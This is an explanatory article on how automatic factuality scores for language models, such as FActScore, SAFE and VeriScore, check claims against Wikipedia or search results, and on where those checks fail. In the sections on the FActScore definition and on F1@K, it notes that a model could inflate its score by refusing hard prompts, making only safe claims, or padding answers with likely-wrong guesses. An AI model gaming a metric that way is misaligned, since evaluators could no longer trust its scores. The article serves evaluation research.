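# Wikipedia and Search Results as Ground Truth in Factuality Scores for Language Models

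## What it means to score truth against a reference source

An automatic factuality score estimates how much of a language model's answer is correct. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can mix true and false statements in a single sentence, and checking thousands of long answers by hand is slow and expensive. Scoring software splits each answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. It compares each claim with a reference source, usually English Wikipedia or web search results, and calculates the share of claims that the source supports, called the answer's factual precision. Developers use these scores to rank models and sometimes to train them.

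Any reference source leaves out some true things and gets others wrong, and both faults pass into the score. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Here is an invented answer to a request for a biography of Hibo Wardere, a campaigner in London:

> Hibo Wardere is a Somali-born campaigner against female genital mutilation (FGM). She came to London as a refugee in 1989 and later worked as an FGM educator in the borough of Waltham Forest. She is an Honorary Freewoman of the borough. Her memoir, *Cut*, came out in 2012.

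The answer splits into eight atomic claims, which a reader can check against Wardere's page in English Wikipedia.

| Atomic claim | What the page contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wardere comes from Somalia | Somalia as her birthplace | supported |
| Wardere campaigns against FGM | the same | supported |
| Wardere reached London in 1989 | the same year | supported |
| Wardere came as a refugee | her flight from the civil war | supported |
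| Wardere worked as an FGM educator in Waltham Forest | the same job and borough | supported |
| Wardere is an Honorary Freewoman of Waltham Forest | nothing on the subject | undecided |
| Wardere wrote a memoir called *Cut* | the memoir | supported |
| *Cut* came out in 2012 | April 2016 as the date | refuted |

Six of the eight claims have support, so the biography scores 75%. The page doesn't mention the honour, but the claim about it is true. *Honour for campaigners*, in the local newspaper Waltham Forest Echo, covered the town hall ceremony. Seven of the eight claims are therefore correct, which is 87.5%. If the model had made up an award instead, the score would still be 75%, because the page wouldn't mention that either.

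### The FActScore definition

The calculation above follows a definition that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, gave for a score of the same name, usually written FActScore:

f(y) = (1/|A_y|) Σ I[a is supported by C], summed over every a in A_y

FActScore(M) = E[f(M_x) | M_x responds], averaged over every x in X

M is the language model under test, X is a set of prompts, and y = M_x is the model's response to a prompt x in X. A_y is the list of atomic claims in y, and |A_y| is the number of claims in the list. C is the reference source. The indicator I equals 1 if C supports the claim a and 0 if it does not, so the sum counts the supported claims. For the Wardere biography, f(y) = 6/8. The second line averages f over the prompts that the model answers (E stands for expected value).

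Prompts that the model declines drop out of the average, so a model can raise its score by refusing the hard ones. A model can also raise its score by making only a few safe claims, because the formula measures precision and ignores recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer covers. Min and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend publishing the refusal rate and the number of claims per answer next to the score. Answers also count equally regardless of length. If the source supports 9 of 10 claims in one answer and 30 of 60 in another, the score is 70%, although the source supports only 56% of all the claims.

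The definition rests on three assumptions:

1. Whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate.
2. Every claim in an answer has the same weight.
3. Pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap with each other.

Min and colleagues chose biographies as the task and Wikipedia as the source because the pair meets these conditions "to a reasonable degree", and their own data give some idea of the degree. Two people labelling the same claims agreed about 91% of the time. The researchers attributed roughly 70% of the disagreements to the claims themselves being debatable. One was "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". The title of Fischer's Wikipedia page calls him an inventor, but he commercialised the metal detector, which already existed, and is known for that.

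Equal weight is a convenience. Getting Wardere's country of birth wrong would lower the score as much as getting the date of her book wrong. The weights also depend on how the splitter divides the text. If it merged "reached London in 1989" and "came as a refugee" into one claim, the same biography would drop from 6/8 to 5/7, or 71%. In the FActScore data, a model proposed the claims and human annotators then revised them, splitting them in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

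A reference source can contradict itself. The text of the Wikipedia page on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See, while a table on the same page gave 2008. A model that gives either year can be scored right or wrong depending on which passage the checker reads.

### "Supported by C" and "true"

Min and colleagues deliberately included the reference source, C, in the formula. They argue that the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a source that end users consider trustworthy, whereas earlier work often treated factual precision as a matter of one global truth. They point to research on fact verification, where sources contradict each other fairly often. Choosing a source lets a checker settle an otherwise open-ended question by reading. Developers can also change the source to suit the topic, using a collection of news articles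 for recent events or scientific papers for research findings.

The score can't be interpreted without knowing C, the reference source. For example, adding the local newspaper to C raises the Wardere biography's score from 75% to 87.5%.

Descriptions of the results often leave out the source C, starting with the original paper. Min and colleagues define the score as support from a given source, but then describe commercial models as "riddled with errors" and rank some models as more "factual" than others. The prompt for their automatic checker also contains passages from Wikipedia, then the claim, then the words "True or False?", rather than a question about whether the source supports the claim.

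Lage and Ostermann (2025) restate the three assumptions faithfully in *OpenFActScore*, a version of FActScore that runs on openly available models, but they present the tool as a way to evaluate "the factual correctness of model outputs". They also distinguish two kinds of hallucination (the usual word for a model's fabrications): text that contradicts the material it should follow, and text that goes beyond that material and may well be true. They suggest that FActScore is designed to detect the first kind. It does, but it gives the same zero to a claim that merely goes beyond the source. One paper can't show that the whole field makes this mistake, but this one shows how easily even researchers who have just drawn the distinction can lose track of it.

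### From three labels to two

Older fact-checking datasets kept contradiction and silence apart. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built a collection of 185,445 claims for testing programs that verify statements against Wikipedia. Annotators took sentences from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages, turned them into short claims and altered many of these, for example by negating them or replacing a name. In a separate step, annotators gave each claim one of three labels. Supported and Refuted both required them to pick out the sentences that proved the point. NotEnoughInfo was for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle, because they were too general or too specific. (The advice was to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, so the label presumably also covers some evidence that nobody found in time.)

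The guidelines were strict about refutation. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose NotEnoughInfo for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, though many readers would call the claim refuted. Because a person can hold two citizenships, refuting the claim required something more explicit, such as a sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship.

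Of the 65,414 training claims in FEVER that lack support, 35,639 are undecided and the rest are refuted. Merging the two labels loses this distinction for all of these claims. People wrote the claims for a dataset, so the proportion is weak evidence of what language models produce.

Before FActScore, researchers were already grouping refuted claims with claims that the evidence neither supported nor refuted. *TRUE* (2022), a re-evaluation of methods for judging factual consistency, reused FEVER by treating supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. That is defensible when a text must stay within its source, as a summary must, because adding outside information is then a fault even when the information is true. But the same two labels are a problem when used to test whether a statement about the world is correct, since a claim the source doesn't support may still be true.

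FActScore's human annotators used a single label, "Not-supported", both for claims that Wikipedia contradicted and for claims it contained no evidence for. In a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia, for example, the claim that she appeared in the series *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is labelled Not-supported, and the label doesn't show which of the two applies. Another claim, "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", counts as unsupported because a passage describes Oboh as a Canadian architect. As in the Shakira case, FEVER's rule would leave this claim undecided, but FActScore deducts for it.

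The annotators did have a third label, Irrelevant, but it serves a different purpose from NotEnoughInfo. It marks claims that are off topic or that depend on an earlier unsupported claim. For example, once the claim that Garcia appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is judged unsupported, the further claim that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show becomes irrelevant. The published figures imply that such claims stay in the denominator and so count as failures. For ChatGPT, supported claims made up 50.0% of the total and refusals 14.2%. Dividing 50.0 by the remaining 85.8 gives the reported score of 58.3%. Leaving out the irrelevant claims would have given 64.5%.

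### When silence counts against a claim

The closed-world assumption treats whatever a source does not state as false. The term comes from logic and database theory, where Raymond Reiter formalised it in 1978. The assumption works well for a complete payroll, since anyone not listed does not work there. Under the open-world assumption, a statement missing from the source may be true or false. Database theorists also have a compromise, which applies the closed-world assumption only to the parts of a database that someone has declared complete. An encyclopedia's list of a country's prime ministers could reasonably be declared complete, but not its account of a person's life.

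How much a claim's absence from a source should count against it depends on the probability, t, that the source would mention the claim if it were true. Encyclopedia pages seldom deny things that never happened, so if we assume that a false claim is almost always absent, finding nothing on the page multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about (1 − t). The following values of t are illustrative guesses, and each claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. For a leading role in a famous film, t might be 0.9, and absence from the page lowers the chance to about 9%. For a donation to charity, t might be 0.1, and the chance falls only to about 47%. A closed-world score gives both claims zero, even though the second is almost as likely to be true as it was before the page was checked.

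The FActScore data contains both kinds of claim. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that answers from web search results, and sorted them by what was wrong. They labeled seven "page-level contradiction", which they say often means that Wikipedia lacks a fact it should have mentioned if the fact were true. In one case, a model listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye, but neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other. That is decent evidence against the claim, since either page could have mentioned a notable role. In another, the model wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities, which his page doesn't mention. "Contradiction" is the wrong word for this case, because Wikipedia would quite likely not mention the donations even if he had made them.

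Sometimes the source contains a fact but the search misses it. In the same sample, annotators marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul* as unsupported. Wikipedia's page about *Românul* includes this fact, but its page about Arbore does not.

The value of t also falls for people with little coverage on Wikipedia. Besides her honour, Wardere's page omits that she founded the non-profit Educate Not Mutilate, a nontrivial fact about a campaigner that *Education to end mutilation* (Munro, 2023) reported. The claim about her memoir was true throughout, but checks against Wikipedia gave different results. It counts as supported in the hand-scored biography because her page now mentions the book, whereas the 2023 study gave it as an example of a true claim that Wikipedia lacked and that the researchers found in Google Books. Either an editor added the book later or the checkers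 missed it.

### Why developers check against a reference

Researchers rely on a source this patchy mainly to save money. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour, which came to about $4 for each biography of some 26 to 41 claims. At that price, the 6,500 biographies they later scored automatically would have cost about $26,000.

Those freelancers worked only from English Wikipedia, which kept the job small, whereas searching everywhere for each claim would have no natural stopping point. If wages were the whole cost, $4 paid for 10 to 16 minutes per biography. FEVER's annotators, who also searched only Wikipedia, could take two to three minutes per claim. At that rate, a biography with 30 claims would take an hour or more.

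A cheaper option is to have a language model judge claims from memory, without a reference. Min and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on biographies written by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. People checking against Wikipedia found 42.5% of the claims supported. ChatGPT's figure was 82.1% from memory and 47.6% when it was given Wikipedia passages, about five points from the human result. This is good evidence that ChatGPT can read Wikipedia roughly as people do, but because the human result also rests on Wikipedia, it is no evidence about the true claims that Wikipedia leaves out.

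## How scoring against Wikipedia works

Min and colleagues used Wikipedia to choose their test subjects as well as to supply the evidence. They started with Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of structured facts, and kept only people who also had a Wikipedia page. They sorted these people into 20 groups, by four regions of the world and five levels of prominence, and drew 183 names evenly across the groups. They measured prominence by the number of times a person appears in Wikipedia or the number of views of the person's page, whichever was larger.

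InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI each received the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Simple rules filtered out refusals. InstructGPT then split the remaining answers into claims, and freelancers corrected the splits. Other freelancers, who had listed fact-checking as their expertise and passed a two-hour test, gave each claim one of the three labels.

The instructions to annotators stated the closed-world assumption: "If the information is not in Wikipedia, click Not-supported." Annotators could not use other sources or their own knowledge. If an answer described someone as friendly and down to earth, annotators had to mark the claim Not-supported unless Wikipedia had something similar about the person's character.

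The instructions also required annotators to reject some claims that are literally true. Annotators had to mark "Liz Taylor and Richard Burton divorced" Not-supported because the couple later remarried, which makes the bare statement misleading. In another example, an answer names the wrong film as the actor Brad Johnson's debut, and the annotator corrects it to *Nam Angels*. If the answer's next sentence mentions that Johnson appeared in *Nam Angels*, that claim now duplicates the correction, so the annotator must mark it Irrelevant and the model loses credit for a true claim that Wikipedia supports.

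Annotators could search all of Wikipedia, but they spent only about 25 minutes on three biographies of the same person. When all three models had answered, the biographies contained around 100 claims, which left about 15 seconds per claim, including the time to rewrite faulty sentences. Pairs of annotators agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's.

The scores below are out of date because newer models replaced all three products long ago, but the labels still serve as a standard for testing automatic scorers. The last column leaves out irrelevant claims for all three models, as the earlier recalculation did for ChatGPT.

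| Model | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | No answer | Score | Score without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

PerplexityAI lost more points to irrelevant claims than to unsupported ones, because it often pasted in search results about something else. In one published example, an answer about John Estes describes William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. Marking such an answer down is reasonable, but it means that PerplexityAI's score of 71.5% reflects claims about the wrong subject as well as claims that Wikipedia didn't support.

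### Thirty unsupported claims

Min and colleagues had expected PerplexityAI to score higher because it could look things up, so they sorted a random sample of 30 of its unsupported claims by type. The table gives the full breakdown, including the seven page-level contradictions mentioned earlier.

| Cause | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts a word, name or number | 10 (33.3%) | Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023 (Wikipedia has 2020) |
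| A sentence contradicts the claim less directly | 3 (10%) | The film *Zero* was a success (Wikipedia has it as a commercial failure) |
| "Page-level contradiction" | 7 (23.3%) | Kang Ji-hwan donated money to charities (his page has nothing on this) |
| Subjective claim | 5 (16.7%) | Chadwick Boseman's achievements will prove heroic |
| Irrelevant claim | 1 (3.3%) | Little information exists about Zamfir Arbore |
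| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 (3.3%) | *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards |
| Annotation error | 3 (10%) | Arbore worked on the staff of *Românul* |

Only 13 of the 30 claims conflict with a particular sentence. Because the sample is small, the true share of page-level contradictions could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 41%.

This hardly matters for PerplexityAI. About 12% of the claims in its answers were not supported, so page-level contradictions lowered its score by roughly three points and annotation errors by about one. InstructGPT, with 43% of its claims unsupported, could have lost far more points because of information missing from Wikipedia. The mix of error types might also be quite different for InstructGPT, since it wrote from memory and PerplexityAI wrote from search results.

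### The automatic estimator

The software version follows the same steps without the freelancers. InstructGPT splits the answer into claims, and nobody corrects them. A program takes the subject's Wikipedia page from a copy dated 1 April 2023 and cuts it into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). A retriever picks the five passages that best match each claim. The verifier, another language model, then answers the true-or-false prompt. If the verifier's probabilities for "True" and "False" are available, the program compares them; otherwise it looks for either word in the reply.

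When the page doesn't cover a claim, none of the five passages can show whether the claim is true, but the verifier still has to choose between true and false. This happens with claims about Hibo Wardere's honour, which her page doesn't mention.

The estimator also uses only the subject's own Wikipedia page, while the annotators could use others. It therefore can't find Arbore's job at *Românul*, which the annotators missed too. If it rejects the claim, its verdict matches the human label and counts as correct, although both are wrong.

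Min and colleagues compared this design with three others. The first gives the verifier the claim but no passages. The second, called nonparametric probability (NP), hides each token of the claim in turn, estimates how likely the hidden token is using a separate model that draws on a body of text, and applies a cut-off to the average. The third passes a claim only if both NP and the passage-reading verifier pass it.

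Combining NP with the language model's judgment guards against guessing by the model. A small version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, judged "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" to be supported even when given passages to check, while NP rejected the claim. Min and colleagues attribute LLaMA's judgment to an association between the name and the nationality.

### How wrong verdicts cancel out

The paper's headline figure for the estimator is an error rate below 2%, which is the gap between the human score and the automatic score for a whole model. This gap can be tiny even when many individual verdicts are wrong. If the estimator wrongly passes ten claims and wrongly fails ten others, the score doesn't change.

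Min and colleagues also measured how well each method identifies individual unsupported claims, using answers that humans had split into claims. P is the share of the method's flagged claims that humans also flagged, and R is the share of human-flagged claims that the method also flagged. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect method scores 100. This F1 evaluates the checker, unlike F1@K, which scores answers. Each cell below gives the gap in percentage points, then the F1.

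| Method | InstructGPT's answers | ChatGPT's answers | PerplexityAI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.5 / 52.2 | 8.3 / 45.0 | 21.5 / 25.7 |
| ChatGPT from memory | 39.6 / 40.0 | 31.7 / 25.4 | 3.3 / 25.4 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 5.1 / 87.5 | 6.8 / 80.2 | 0.8 / 65.8 |
| LLaMA with passages | 14.1 / 78.7 | 17.1 / 61.9 | 0.1 / 51.1 |
| LLaMA with passages and NP | 1.4 / 83.2 | 0.4 / 70.5 | 9.9 / 53.3 |

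No single method comes within two points of the human score for all three models. The headline result uses the best method for each model, but someone testing a new model has no human score to identify the best method. Min and colleagues advise running both of their best estimators. In a small trial outside biographies, they had ChatGPT summarise ten research papers and checked the claims against a collection of papers in the field. The gap between the estimated and human scores in that trial was 7.4 points.

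Some estimates come close to the human score almost by accident. ChatGPT judging from memory came within 3.3 points of the human score for PerplexityAI, but it was no better than random guessing at identifying unsupported claims. On ChatGPT's own answers, random guessing missed the human score by 8.3 points and LLaMA with passages missed it by 17.1, although LLaMA was clearly better at judging individual claims.

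For ChatGPT's answers, LLaMA with NP came closest to the human score, with a gap of 0.4 points. Humans found about 42 of every 100 claims unsupported. If LLaMA with NP flags about the same number, its precision and recall both equal its F1 of 70.5%. It therefore correctly flags about 30 of the 42 unsupported claims, misses the other 12, and wrongly flags 12 that Wikipedia supports. Roughly a quarter of its verdicts are wrong, but the score is almost exactly right because the two kinds of error cancel out.

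Whether the errors cancel depends on the model under test. Let p be the true share of supported claims, a the rate at which the estimator passes unsupported claims, and b the rate at which it fails supported ones:

estimated score − true score = (1 − p)a − pb

In the example, p is 0.58, a is about 0.29 and b is about 0.21, so the two terms are equal. If a and b stay the same for a better model, with 90% of its claims supported, the estimate is only about 74%, because there are few unsupported claims to pass by mistake and many supported ones to fail.

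The same estimator did score PerplexityAI, the best of the three models, 9.9 points too low. However, a and b vary between models. With these values, InstructGPT's score would have been about eight points too high, when in fact it was 1.4 points too low. The formula explains how a gap can arise, but predicting the gap for a new model requires fresh human labels.

ChatGPT with retrieved passages judged individual claims most accurately, and most of its mistakes were accepting claims that lacked support. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its wrong verdicts. In 70% of them, the passages held no direct evidence for or against the claim, and in 17%, another passage interfered with the judgment. Only 3% occurred even though ChatGPT had the right passage, so reading comprehension was rarely the problem. Confirming that an actor's page doesn't mention a film requires reading the whole page, but ChatGPT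 saw only five passages.

Changing the software while keeping Wikipedia also changes the scores a good deal. OpenFActScore, by Lage and Ostermann, uses the open model Olmo as the splitter and Google's Gemma as the verifier. The same GPT-4 biographies score 73.1% with the original ChatGPT verifier, 59.9% with LLaMA and NP, and 50.1% with OpenFActScore.

The low OpenFActScore figures most likely come from the step that splits text into claims. When Gemma judged the claims from the original human study, ChatGPT scored 60.0%, close to the human score of 58.3%. In the full pipeline, where Olmo did the splitting, ChatGPT scored 46.5%, though on biographies of a different set of people.

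Lage and Ostermann emphasise that their scores correlate with both original versions at over 0.99 across ten models. This is a good result for ranking models cheaply, though a high correlation is easy to get when the scores run from 9% to 50%. The versions rank the top models differently where scores are close. LLaMA with NP places ChatGPT half a point above GPT-4, while the other two put GPT-4 first. All three check claims against Wikipedia, so their agreement doesn't rule out errors that come from Wikipedia.

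### Wikipedia marked against Wikipedia

Min and colleagues point out that PerplexityAI should have scored 100% if it had copied the right Wikipedia page. They mean this as a criticism of PerplexityAI, but it also shows that the scoring is partly circular. For a chatbot with web access, the score partly measures whether it chose Wikipedia over other pages. A chatbot that took Wardere's honour from her local newspaper would lose a point it would have kept by copying her Wikipedia page.

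Copying from Wikipedia did not always earn credit. The claim about Nadiadwala and *Kick* matched a Wikipedia sentence saying the film had brought him various awards for a debut director. But a table in Wikipedia listed only one such award, and Min and colleagues judged the table to be right because the sentence cited a news article that didn't back it up. Under the formula, a claim that matches a passage in the reference source has support, but the annotators marked this one Not-supported, in effect judging whether it was true. PerplexityAI also lost credit for the line about Boseman's heroic achievements, a critic's opinion that it had copied from a quotation in Wikipedia.

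The circularity is less of a problem when a model can't look up the Wikipedia page as it writes. It may well have been trained on Wikipedia, but agreement with the page is still at least some evidence that the model hasn't made things up.

The comparison with human writers has a more serious problem, because the human biographies probably came from Wikipedia itself. Min and colleagues used the automatic estimator to score twelve models on 500 new people, along with a set of human-written biographies, and concluded that all the models were "substantially less factual than humans". The human biographies came from DBpedia, a project that extracts data from Wikipedia. Min and colleagues don't specify which part of DBpedia they used, but the only obvious candidate is its abstracts, which are the opening passages of Wikipedia articles. *DBpedia Abstracts* (Brümmer, 2016) describes a corpus built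 from these abstracts as "annotated Wikipedia texts".

If so, the human baseline compares the top of a Wikipedia page with the page itself. A flawless estimator would score it at nearly 100%, with any difference due to edits made between the two copies, so a shortfall would mostly measure the estimator's own mistakes. The baseline is therefore a useful check on the software but a weak test of people. A historian who wrote the same biographies from archives would probably score lower, because some of what the archives contain isn't in Wikipedia.

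For the human baseline, DBpedia had no biography for 11% of the 500 people, and Min and colleagues counted those cases as abstentions by the human writers. Chatbots of early 2023 very likely made more factual errors than Wikipedia's editors, but this comparison can't show how many more.

### Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta, uses Wikipedia for a different reason. It distinguishes factuality from extrinsic hallucination, which it defines as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If the model answers Tokyo, it is wrong, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it isn't hallucinating under this definition, because the answer is consistent with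 its training data.

Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute for a commercial model's full training data, which is impractical to check claims against. They assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia. They exclude web search because search results may be newer than the training data.

Under this definition, a model that repeats an error from Wikipedia should pass, because it is consistent with its training data. Gaps in Wikipedia's coverage become a more serious problem, because training data contains far more than Wikipedia. A model that learned about Wardere's honour from a newspaper article in its training data would fail the check, even though it had not hallucinated by the test's own definition.

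The part of HalluLens that deals with long answers, LongWiki, works in these steps:

1. A Llama model from Meta writes questions from sections of Wikipedia pages rated as good quality. It discards any question that the section can't answer.
2. The final set has 250 questions. They come from the better-connected half of the pages, because models refuse too many questions on obscure topics.
3. The model under test answers, and a larger Llama model extracts the claims that can be checked.
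4. A retriever looks at the page behind the question and at pages whose titles contain names from the question. It selects five passages for each claim.
5. The larger Llama model gives a verdict. Undecided claims count as hallucinations, along with refuted ones.

Among 13 models, factual precision ran from 38% for Mistral Nemo to 71% for GPT-4o, with an average of about 52%.

Bang and colleagues then had people check 500 claims by hand. The annotators first judged each claim from the five retrieved passages alone, and if those weren't enough, they searched the rest of Wikipedia. The pipeline's final verdict matched theirs for 76.8% of the claims and differed for the other 116. For 77 claims (15.4%), the retriever had missed relevant evidence in Wikipedia. For 25 claims (5%), the annotators could find nothing in Wikipedia that would verify the claim.

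In 6.8% of cases, the pipeline missed a passage but still judged the claim correctly. If that percentage refers to all 500 claims, it covers 34 of the 77 retrieval failures. The other 43 failures would then account for at most 43 of the 116 mismatches, so better retrieval alone would not fix most of them.

One of the lucky cases was the claim "Human hair is made of keratin". The retriever failed to find the best evidence, and Bang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have relied on what it already knew. If so, the verdict is right, but the score rests partly on the verifier's memory instead of entirely on Wikipedia. This did no harm here, but in the FActScore tests, similar reliance on prior associations led to Samuel Oboh being wrongly judged Nigerian.

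The 5% figure is fairly encouraging for the use of Wikipedia as a reference. On average, the pipeline marked nearly half of the claims it checked as unsupported. If the 500 claims are typical, gaps in Wikipedia can explain only about a tenth of those verdicts.

However, the choice of questions makes the result look better than it otherwise would. Every question came from a well-kept, well-connected page that contained the answer, and there may not be such a page when someone requests the biography of a little-known campaigner. The annotators also looked only in Wikipedia, so nobody knows how many of the 25 claims they couldn't verify were true.

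## How scoring against web search results works

A web search can reach pages outside Wikipedia, such as the newspaper report of Hibo Wardere's honour. The scorer also doesn't need the relevant page chosen in advance, so it can check answers to almost any question. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of scorer with human judgment on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators with full access to the internet judged each claim, and their majority verdict was treated as correct. The automatic FActScore, which checks claims against one Wikipedia page per person, matched that verdict for 70% of the claims. SAFE, which uses Google searches, matched it for 84%.

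SAFE still disagreed with the annotators about some 120 claims. Both relied on the same web, so apart from the annotators' own mistakes, the errors must come from how SAFE searches and reads, not from gaps in the web. For each search result, SAFE usually gets only a title and a snippet, the line or two of text that Google shows under the link.

### SAFE

Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. It works in these steps:

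1. A language model splits the answer into claims, using FActScore's prompt with a short task description in front.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "His notable film credits include *The Game*" has to name the actor, Lanny Flaherty.
3. The model discards claims that it considers irrelevant to the question.
4. For each remaining claim, the model writes a search query, looks at the results and writes another query in light of them, five in all. The results come from Google through Serper, a service that supplies them to software.
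5. The model reasons over everything it has collected and decides whether the results support the claim.

FActScore does not need the rewriting because it compares every claim with the subject's own page, where "his" is seldom ambiguous, while a search engine lacks that context.

The relevance check removes relevant claims along with irrelevant ones. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts containing 211 claims. The check removed 11% of the claims, and 58% of those were relevant. One of these relevant claims gave the construction dates of Castello Maniace in Sicily, in an answer about beautiful castles. The sample is only about 23 removals, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in its own relevance filter. Where two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of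 the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

Dropping the check also distorts the score, because true but off-topic claims then count toward it. In the same study, filtering lowered factual precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. Off-topic claims probably account for only part of that drop, since the filter also removed relevant claims.

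The searches make SAFE slow. Zhao and colleagues measured 29 minutes and $0.49 per answer when the steps ran one after another, compared with 40 seconds and $0.02 for FActScore. They also found many duplicates among the results of the five searches. Their own scorer, BAFE, first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the claim. BAFE took seven minutes, cost $0.07 and agreed with the annotators on 89% of the claims.

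Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra searches add more noise than evidence. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because BAFE was also given a whole Wikipedia page, and everyone in the test had one. A fair test would vary only the number of searches.

### VeriScore

Many answers contain sentences that nobody could check. One model, asked for a simple explanation of why beetroot is red, compared the pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape. FActScore and SAFE extract the comparison as a claim, although no source is likely to support it. Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims. Each describes a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. They prompt the extraction model to skip opinions, personal experiences, hypothetical cases and advice.

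The model extracts claims from the answer one sentence at a time. With each sentence, it also receives the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence. This context lets it replace pronouns with names during extraction, so VeriScore needs no separate rewriting step. The extractor performed roughly as hoped in tests on answers by GPT-4, finding 2.31 claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 per sentence in short stories.

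Song and colleagues showed three annotators the claims that each method had extracted from 120 texts. The annotators preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of the 360 comparisons. The comparison somewhat favored VeriScore because the researchers left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. That check might have removed some of the trivial claims that the annotators complained about, such as "3.2 is a number".

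VeriScore then enters the claim itself into Google, word for word, again through Serper. The verifier receives the title, link and snippet of up to ten results, and never opens the pages. The rules for its verdict are strict:

- **Supported:** the results support every part of the claim and contradict none of it.
- **Refuted:** the results contradict at least one part of the claim, and nothing supports that part.
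- **Undecided:** the results neither support nor contradict some part of the claim, or they conflict with each other about it.

(Song and colleagues call the last two "contradicted" and "inconclusive".)

Under these rules, a claim with more parts can fail in more ways. Suppose a search finds support for each part of a true claim 90% of the time, independently of the others. A claim with three parts would count as supported only 73% of the time. VeriScore's claims tend to be long. Those from simple explanations averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies. Splitting them further doesn't always help. One answer contained the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A search might confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing whether the victory solidified the reputation.

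### F1@K

Because factual precision ignores recall, VeriScore uses F1@K, a formula from SAFE that also rewards the number of supported claims. Let N be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the source supports:

P = S/N

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

P is factual precision. R stands in for recall, and it reaches its maximum once the answer has K supported claims. S is a plain count. (An early version of the VeriScore paper also divides S by the number of claims, evidently a slip, which the published version corrects.)

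The Wardere biography makes eight claims (N = 8), and her Wikipedia page supports six of them (S = 6). Song and colleagues used K = 26 for biographies, which gives a P of 75%, an R of 6/26, or 23%, and an F1@K of 35%. When S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(N + K), which here is 12/34. If the scorer also found the newspaper report about the honour, S would rise to 7 and the score to 14/34, or 41%.

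An answer with exactly K claims gets a score equal to its factual precision. Shorter answers score below their precision and longer ones above it. If another model writes a biography with 60 claims and the source supports 30 of them, its precision is 50%. But R is 100%, so F1@K is 67%, nearly double the figure for the Wardere biography.

The simplified formula also implies that when a response has fewer than K supported claims, adding another claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being judged supported is more than half the current score. For the Wardere biography that threshold is about 18%, so a model could raise its expected score by adding guesses that are probably wrong.

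Song and colleagues found a gap in scores between two versions of GPT-3.5, which they attributed to answer length. The version that wrote about 9 sentences per answer averaged 43.5, and the one that wrote about 16 averaged 56.0.

Scores also depend on the choice of K. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on SAFE's test questions with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in all the models' answers to a given kind of question, so a model's score depends on which other models are tested. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies using values of K from several groups of models. One model scored 44.2 with K = 5, the median for a group that included several models with extremely short answers, and 33.1 with K = 29. The order of the six models stayed the same, so differences in K mainly distort comparisons between papers.

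*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) avoids K by reporting factual precision and the number of supported claims separately. It argues that the median is a poor estimate of how many claims an answer should contain. That seems right, and reporting the two numbers separately also lets readers see whether a model improved by being more accurate or by writing more.

### What "unsupported" mostly means

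Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using the search results that VeriScore retrieved. The claims came from models' answers to several kinds of question.

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Refuted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Undecided because evidence is missing | 128 | 40% |
| Undecided because results conflict | 7 | 2.2% |

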